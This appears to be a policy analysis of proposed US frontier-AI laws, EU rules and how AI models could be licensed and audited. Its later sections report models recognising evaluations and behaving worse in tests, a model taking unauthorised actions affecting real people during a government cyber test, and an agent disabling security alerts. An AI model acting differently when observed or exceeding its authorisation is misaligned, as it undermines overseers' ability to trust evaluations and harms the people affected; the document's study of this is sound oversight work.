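Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a non-profit that also promoted SB 813, favours a competitive market of verifiers, Capitol Releases reports. He argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to write perfect rules and make them permanent. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute also wants audits for all frontier developers, AP reports. But the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. Five companies may not provide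 enough work to keep several competing verifiers in business.

### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model, by finding that its development, release or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, but would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time for this.

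A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. If the Secretary makes a full written finding, he can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it as often as necessary, with new findings each time. The order also covers modified copies of the model and, normally, later models that the developer trains mainly on its output. A court can review the final order, but it can suspend a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

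The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would therefore rule out some of the improvised interventions of June 2026. But a government that gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival, might still be able to use export controls.

"Imminent" is also a demanding condition. An official could not delay a release just because they thought the developer had done too little testing. The Secretary could intervene only if there was already evidence of a present or impending danger, and a developer that tested badly would be less likely to produce that evidence.

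### Trahan's revision and the fight over state laws

California, New York and Illinois already have safety laws for frontier developers. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the ban targets these three states' laws. The ban was narrower than the three-year ban in the June draft, but it had no end date.

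Trahan revised her outline on 19 November so that the federal rules would be a minimum and states could keep or pass stricter ones. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The technology industry wants a single national set of AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because companies would adopt AI faster and pay more tax. That estimate depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers state AI laws in general, not just the few about catastrophic risk.

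Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the ban on state laws. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, also criticised the ban, while two software and technology trade associations supported the draft. Trahan's floor removes Bullock's main objection, but also the industry's main reason to support the bill.

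### Bills that would make developers wait

Several members of Congress want the government to examine a model before the public can use it. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model, along with details of its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for abilities that might help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

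According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that private testers have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace the government. He has a good point about clearances, since a tester who doesn't know how a secret weapon works may not recognise when a model gives useful advice about it. But under his bill a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. If several developers submitted models in the same month, an overstretched NSA might let one through by default. American chemicals law worked in a similar way before 2016.

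Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. He introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. He argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

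The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, much as the NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts for comments. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could pass stronger laws. An evaluator working at the company every day could notice a dangerous ability months before release, when the developer can still change the model easily.

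Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would license AI companies as well as their riskiest models. Executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their company was complying with safety rules. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities. The framework would also bar companies from owning both AI models and the infrastructure they run on, and keep AI companies out of search and social media. Google does all of these things, so it would have to break itself up. Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many other firms would have to do the same.

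The case for licensing companies is that some dangers come from poor security or reckless managers, which a test of one model will not reveal. Jayapal's version is harder to pass than a safety law needs to be, because it also deals with disputes over monopoly and union rights.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's agency

Anthropic has supported both a weak and a strong federal power to stop models. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. It would apply to developers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators. The evaluators would have to report any imminent danger within 72 hours. They would also have to register with the Commerce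 Department, a weaker requirement than the licence in the FRONTIER Act.

To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model might soon kill or badly injure over 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Baker Botts explains that no other federal agency could suspend a model.

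Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises these limits and points out that developers might pay their own evaluators. Both complaints also apply to the FRONTIER Act, which uses almost the same casualty figure and lets developers hire their IVOs. The figure refers to the size of a threatened disaster, so officials could act before 50 people had died.

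The bigger difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop the model and then defend the decision at a hearing, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until a judge agrees to stop it. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the delay might be short if the evidence were clear. If the model's abilities are uncertain or the evidence is classified, a judge may hesitate while the model spreads. But a judge is better placed than a cabinet secretary to resist a president who wants to punish a company. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

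Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency like the FAA, and he published a fuller outline of possible legislation on 30 November. Common Dreams reports that developers would have to assess risks before training a powerful model or using it internally, and the government could block a model that failed independent tests. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Checks at release would come too late to prevent some of the dangers that concern him, because a company could already be using the model to design a more powerful one.

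Amodei's outline goes well beyond his company's draft bill, and the comparison with the FAA only partly supports it. The FAA can refuse a certificate, but it delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. An AI agency with the same powers and too few experts could make the same mistake of delegating most of its certification work to the companies it regulates.

Other critics distrust the large developers' motives. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many of the developers' safety concerns are sincere, but says they also face competition from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate that such open models were a little over four months behind the leading American ones. A law that made downloadable models harder to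 offer would protect the large developers' sales. That is a reason to examine who benefits from each clause, but the dangers may still be real. Representative Greg Casar also criticises Amodei, but he wants stricter rules and would ban superintelligent AI.

### One developer under each proposal

Consider an invented developer that has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years. It has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to release it. If each proposal were fully in force and covered the model, the developer's position would be as follows:

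- **SB 813.** The developer can ask a verifier for an assessment or ignore the scheme. Nobody can use this law to stop the release or fine the company for staying out.
- **FRONTIER Act.** The developer is in the top tier. It tests the model itself, publishes a report and releases the model without asking permission, while its IVO continues to assess its safeguards. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend the model for 45 days and then for another 90, or 135 days in all before any renewal.
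- **Trahan's revision.** The developer must also obey any stricter state law.
- **American AI Security Act.** The NSA tests the model for 30 to 60 days. The developer generally has to follow its recommendations, but can go ahead if the agency runs out of time.
- **MONITOR Act.** The developer needs approval before it can release the model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Government evaluators are already working inside the company, and the government can use its emergency power if they find a serious and immediate danger.
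- **Anthropic's draft.** A registered evaluator reviews the developer and its models. Only a federal judge can stop the release, at the Commerce Department's request.
- **Jayapal's charter.** The company is almost certainly worth more than $1 billion, so it first needs a charter from Congress. If the model counts as high-risk, it must also pass tests in a government facility.

The FRONTIER Act allows a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a developer that refuses to let its IVO see important records for 30 days could be fined up to $30 million. If a developer keeps selling a suspended model, the limit rises to $10 million a day, or $300 million over 30 days, and anyone who wilfully breaks the suspension order can go to prison for up to ten years.

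The developer's revenue averages about $5.5 million a day, so the smaller fine would take less than a fifth of a day's revenue. A company racing to release a profitable model might choose to pay it. The larger fine would exceed the developer's average daily revenue, so defying an emergency order would make little financial sense. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also promise civil penalties, but their announcement gives no amounts.

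### Europe's code of practice

The European Union already uses co-regulation for the most capable models. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI, with extra safety duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups. The European Commission, the EU's executive, approved the code in August 2025 and can replace an inadequate code with its own rules.

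Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and convince the Commission by other means that it complies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, while xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework, assesses each model and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on it, normally before putting the model on the market. The developer must usually bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. It does not have to wait for approval. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide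 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the invented developer had a turnover of $2 billion last year, it could be fined up to $60 million.

The EU system therefore works much like enforced self-regulation, although the AI Office does not have to approve each framework before a release. Unlike California's scheme, it gives developers a reason to take part, because those who stay out face the same duties without an agreed way of meeting them. It is too early to know whether the system makes models safer, since the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

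CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, even though many governments have lost interest in stricter controls. In 2023 OpenAI called for licences for powerful models. Australia's government decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute, but is now planning a regulator.

### What Congress could pass

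Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to Saxena, Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI bill in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House.

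An AI bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax, could then veto it. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that a strong bill would struggle to get that many votes, but that measures such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting might get them.

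These figures favour licensing verifiers rather than models. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure and outside audits. The June executive order explicitly rejected compulsory approval of models, so the president would probably veto the MONITOR Act unless he has changed his mind.

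## Whether a safety standard for AI models can be stated and tested

Bills that make developers wait for approval depend on someone being able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. The FAA and the FDA can make comparable judgements because aircraft and drugs have features that make them testable. An argument from analogy works only if frontier models share those features, even if AI, like nuclear power, might kill many people.

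*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Hatz finds that the two fields must be closely similar for a policy to be copied directly, but not for other uses of the comparison. For example, the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. This is a useful warning for AI diplomacy even though software is very different from uranium.

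Licensing AI is an attempt to copy regulation directly from other industries. One work that Hatz reviewed recommends "affirmative safety", a principle of nuclear regulation under which a developer must show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. Somebody would have to choose those limits for AI and find a way to measure the risks.

### What a regulator needs in order to license a product

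The regulator needs five things:

- a definition of the product, so that everyone knows which changes require a new licence;
- a harm that it can measure;
- a test that predicts how the product will behave in use;
- a threshold that separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones;
- enough time to finish testing before the product changes.

The maker of a new drug wants to sell a particular molecule at certain doses for a certain disease. Phase I trials usually test it for toxic effects in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II trials test whether it seems to work in a larger group of patients. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or another treatment, often in thousands of patients. The company states in advance which result, or endpoint, it will measure. The FDA looks for a benefit that chance is unlikely to explain and that outweighs the side effects.

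The size of a trial limits what it can reveal. If a drug kills 1 patient in 1,000, the chance that it kills none of 3,000 patients is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so a trial of that size would probably expose the problem. If the drug kills 1 in 10,000, that chance rises to 74 percent. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of side effects after approval.

Some outcomes take years to observe, so the FDA often accepts a surrogate, such as a shrinking tumour. But a drug can improve the surrogate and still harm patients. In the 1980s doctors gave two drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. A trial then found that patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. Tests for catastrophic AI risks also have to use surrogates, since testers can't let a model cause a catastrophe.

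Nobody can run thousands of reactors to count the meltdowns either. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each will happen, and multiply by the chance that every safeguard fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor loses outside power 0.03 times a year. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails 2 percent of the time. If both fail, there is a 10 percent chance that nobody restores power before the core overheats:

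0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0000012 a year, or once in about 830,000 years

This assumes that the generators fail independently. If there is also a 0.2 percent chance that a single cause, such as a flood, disables both, the frequency rises to about once in 140,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of all the accident sequences they can think of and compare the total with a benchmark, commonly one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation at the NRC. The NRC doesn't rely on this number alone, because engineers may miss a sequence or underestimate a shared cause. In 2011 a tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators at Fukushima.

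FAA guidance says that a catastrophic failure in an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is 114,000 years, so manufacturers calculate the figure from the failure rates of components. If three independent devices each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion.

This calculation doesn't work for software, because three copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Aviation regulators therefore ask for stricter design, review and testing of software whose errors could do more harm. This approach may be the closest precedent for AI, but engineers can trace each part of a flight-control program to a written requirement, which nobody can do for the billions of numbers that make up an AI model.

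Food is the simplest case. Canned food can carry the spores that cause botulism. At 121°C, heat kills 90 percent of them in about 0.21 minutes. Canners aim to cut the number by a factor of a trillion, which takes twelve tenfold reductions, so the coldest part of the can needs 12 × 0.21, or about 2.5 minutes, at that temperature. A new recipe or can size requires a new calculation, but the spores respond to heat in the factory as they did in the laboratory.

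### Carpenter and Ezell's premises

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether approval regulation would suit frontier models. Daniel Carpenter also led the research on the FDA's deadlines. They argue that compulsory testing and the regulator's veto reinforce each other. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. They also have future products to submit, so they want to keep the regulator's trust. The system rests on six premises:

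1. **The regulator can identify the product.** A molecule is easy to define. An AI model's risks change when somebody fine-tunes it, which means training it further, or connects it to new tools. A thief could also use an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug sits harmlessly on a shelf, so training runs and data centres might need licences too.
2. **It can identify the companies.** The leading AI developers are well known, but cheaper methods could bring in many small ones. Firms that build products from somebody else's model may lack the information to test it properly, so the regulator might need to approve some of their decisions too.
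3. **Tests can measure the risk.** Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades. For many AI harms, nobody can estimate a probability, and some may be harms that nobody has imagined. Bank stress tests had the same weakness before 2008, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Studying a model's internal workings and testing it in realistic settings could supplement attempts to provoke bad behaviour.
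4. **The regulator can see that testing took place.** Drug trials involve hospitals and outside scientists, but an AI developer can test a model in private and keep poor records. Even the FDA has trouble here. Companies had promised 85 further studies of drugs approved in 2008, and had fulfilled only 26 of those promises five years later.
5. **It can see that development is taking place.** Selling an unapproved medicine on a large scale is hard, partly because insurers won't pay for it. A developer might keep a new model secret, but a large training run uses so much computing power that the data centre's owner could notice and report it.
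6. **Other institutions help.** Doctors control who gets a prescription drug, and courts hear claims from injured patients. The equivalent institutions for AI are still at an early stage.

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of reliable indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles to approval regulation, but they do not conclude that it is impossible. In 1906 the federal government could inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but it could not require approval before sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as clinical trials and statistics improved. AI regulators could likewise learn enough from reporting rules to write stricter ones later. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this gradual approach would be of little use if an early failure were catastrophic.

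### Letting the developer make the case

Regulators without a standard test can require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

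In 2024 Clymer and colleagues described four arguments an AI developer might make: that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from weakness is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds as models improve. The developer must then rely more on controls or on the model's trustworthiness.

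A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which helps when nobody knows the right test, but the case still needs good evidence.

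### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers rather than particular models. They argue that a pill normally becomes no riskier after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They think AI is more like banking, because people keep finding new ways to attack a model and its safety depends on continuous monitoring.

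They also doubt that regulators can identify dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It is also unclear whether a computing threshold should count failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. A law that instead applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

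Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. Company-wide rules could address dangers that a test of one model would miss. For example, a capable model might lack information about biological weapons that a weaker model at the same company has, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

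This is a good answer to whom to regulate, but it doesn't settle how safe the company has to be. Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with its loans, whereas an examiner at an AI company would still need to know how much testing is enough and which results are cause for concern.

### Models that change after approval

An AI model is in one respect easier to identify than a drug, because a regulator can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that a file is exactly the one it tested. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can also repeat a fixed set of tests after every update. It is harder to decide which updates are important enough to need a new approval.

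A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of later changes, so a regulator would have to test both the released version and what a skilled user could turn it into. Safeguards that resist fine-tuning would make this requirement much easier to meet, but in 2024 Carpenter and Ezell considered their effectiveness an open question.

### Whether models behave the same way outside a test

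AI models often recognise when they are being tested, unlike a patient's liver in a clinical trial. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before their release. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. This does not mean that it behaved differently in all of those runs.

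OpenAI researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57 to 84 percent of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 5 to 24 percent of the real ones.

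The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. They succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

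OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, but a licence usually requires an absolute standard. If a new model scored 50 percent and the gap between test and real use fell in the same range, it might respect warnings anywhere from 60 to 87 percent of the time in real use. Another test might err in the opposite direction and make a dangerous model look safe.

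Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they were aware of being tested, and found that this awareness shaped a choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result. A regulator would need that estimate to correct a test score.

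Making tests more realistic can be dangerous. In 2026 AISI asked a model, Mythos 5, to retrieve data from a simulated network, and gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

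Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the scenario in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe that nothing is real. This is sensible advice for a licensing agency, because a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated could hurt them after release.

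Researchers are trying to build tests that models cannot easily recognise. AISI has developed a tool that simulates real working conditions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used coding tasks inside an imitation AI laboratory to test whether models would sabotage safety research. OpenAI replays real conversations with identifying details removed, but a simulated tool that gives an inconsistent answer can still reveal to the model that it is being tested. A company would also have to recheck its simulations with each generation of models, because newer models notice flaws that older ones missed.

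Tests of ability are more reliable than tests of intentions, at least when the model succeeds. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the skill to do so, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, that it held back, or that the testers gave it poor tools. Current tests can therefore justify refusing a licence more easily than granting one.

### Where to set the limit

The FRONTIER Act sets figures for the size of a catastrophe but not for its likelihood, whereas the NRC's benchmark for core damage includes a frequency. Without a figure for likelihood, two honest assessors could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is safe enough.

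Anthropic's biology tests have a similar gap. The company asked teams of experts to use Mythos 5.2 on difficult research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but gave none of the reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model did not cross the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would. A regulator could fix that by publishing a numerical cutoff before testing begins, though choosing it would require judging how much risk the public should accept.

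AI has one advantage over medicine here, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If a regulator wanted the same 95 percent confidence as in the drug example that a model fails dangerously in fewer than one task in a million, the developer would have to run about three million tasks without a dangerous failure. That would be impossible with patients but may be affordable with software. But if people gave the model a billion tasks a day, this standard would still allow up to 1,000 dangerous failures daily. The result would also mean little if the test tasks didn't resemble real ones.

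### Testing in time

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test. OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. AISI described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a test that a model passes cannot show how much more the model could do.

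The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 to 60 days, which may be enough to run existing tests but not to build a new one like Zero Energy. An agency would need to pay people to prepare harder tests before the model arrived, for abilities that no model yet has.

Checks would also need to continue after approval. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing slow-changing matters such as management periodically, reassessing a model after a major change or serious incident, and monitoring its everyday behaviour automatically. An auditor would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true. This suits AI better than a fixed-term licence.

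### Models in use before release

An AI developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, which a drug maker cannot do with an unapproved drug. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. According to thezvi, that estimate concerned an internal model newer than Mythos 5.2. A licence required only at release would come after months of this kind of use.

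Internal use also provides evidence, because the model is doing real work. OpenAI monitors its staff's use of its models and found an agent that had disabled security alerts. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it took this to include the alerts. Few testers would have thought to test that scenario. But the monitors can miss incidents, and researchers at an AI company use models differently from the general public. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, who could help outsiders learn about such incidents before a release.

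### What an outside auditor can establish

An agency that relied on auditors would need to know how far to trust their findings. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the developer and mainly assess a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the developer's word and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the developer.

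The best audits in January 2026 reached only the first level. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An agency could therefore require developers to give auditors access to their records and staff now, but it could not yet require proof that they had hidden nothing important.

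Reaching the higher levels will require new tools as well as better access. For example, an auditor might use an AI system to analyse secret training records and report only the conclusions, so that the developer would not have to reveal its methods. The auditor would then also have to establish that this system was reliable. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to start testing advanced audits with researchers and governments before anyone depends on the results.

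## Independence, market structure and state capacity

A good safety test achieves little if the tester depends on the developer for future business, or if officials cannot interpret the result. Frontier AI has about five leading developers, a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for those developers, and a federal testing office with an annual budget of $15 million.

### What would count as capture

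In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. He listed four things they want from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products and help fixing prices. Barriers are often worth more than subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes, had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

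Stigler also tested his theory on trucks, which were taking business from the railways in the early 1930s. Every state limited their size and weight. He found that the weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. The first two results suggest that interest groups shaped the rules. The third could also reflect an effort to protect the roads, since heavy trucks damage poor ones.

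Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but later writers made it the standard account of the idea. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think these writers diagnose capture too readily. A favourite piece of evidence is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' point of view as it got older, but the letter doesn't show whether it did.

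Under Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture, a critic must show what the public interest required, that policy shifted from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry's own efforts caused the shift. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this test exceptionally demanding, because people disagree about the public interest. Carpenter and Moss doubt that any case meets it without controversy. They also distinguish strong capture, which makes regulation worse than having none, from weak capture, which only makes it less useful than it could be. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer. Abolishing the agency is a sensible remedy only for strong capture.

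Suppose an official renews the licence of a lenient AI verifier and joins OpenAI a year later. That is suspicious, but it is weak evidence of capture. The evidence would be much stronger if staff had recommended refusal because the verifier missed dangerous behaviour, and the official had met the developer and then overruled them without any new evidence. To establish this, outsiders would need the staff's advice, the record of the meeting and the test results. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests. Developers would have to publish redacted versions and explain the redactions, which would help, but probably not enough to prove capture.

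### Fees, seats and former colleagues

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that a company should not choose and pay its own auditor. The FRONTIER Act only partly follows that principle. It would bar a large developer's yearly auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or charging a fee that depends on its findings. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would have to disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not just of its client, even though its main customers would be AI developers.

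The standard an IVO applies also leaves room for leniency. The bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives published in July 2026, treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have to estimate the model's benefits as well as its risk. Honest experts could differ enormously on the benefits, and a verifier who wanted to please the client could defend a generous estimate. A government limit on the risk itself would leave less to the verifier's discretion.

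Reserving seats for outsiders on an IVO's board might restrain its managers, as public governors are supposed to do at FINRA, but the bill doesn't require this. It would let state attorneys general choose to receive the verifiers' reports and sue developers that break the rules. If a federal official treated a developer leniently, a state attorney general from another party might still sue. The US Attorney General could block such a suit by suing first over the same violations.

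Staff exchange is harder to control. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a government evaluator needs people who have worked at the leading laboratories, because hardly anyone else has the expertise, and recommends rules on recusal and waiting periods. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who left for private practice had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed employers their skill.

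An evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic might be lenient, or might try to impress the company by finding a flaw its own staff had missed. One who still owns OpenAI shares has a reason to be too strict with Anthropic. Requiring evaluators to sell such shares and to wait a year or two before joining a developer would reduce both problems, though each rule would make recruitment harder. Frontier AI does not yet meet the condition of independence, mainly because developers still choose who examines them.

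### Five developers

Peer supervision worked at American nuclear plants partly because an accident at one could close them all. AI developers are in a similar position to some extent, because a disaster at one company could bring new laws for all of them. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in a November 2026 exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

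The commercial fortunes of frontier AI developers are much less closely connected. The government's export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 forced Anthropic to withdraw the model, while OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5. *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), says the two models had similar capabilities. A customer who lost access to one could therefore turn to the other. Companies have less reason to help a rival avoid trouble when that trouble brings them more business.

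A small group can easily monitor its members, but one member can do a lot of damage by leaving. If four developers delay their models and the fifth does not, the fifth can take their customers. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. Meta's refusal to sign the European code suggests that an industry body without legal powers could do little about a defector.

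### Would verifiers compete on rigour?

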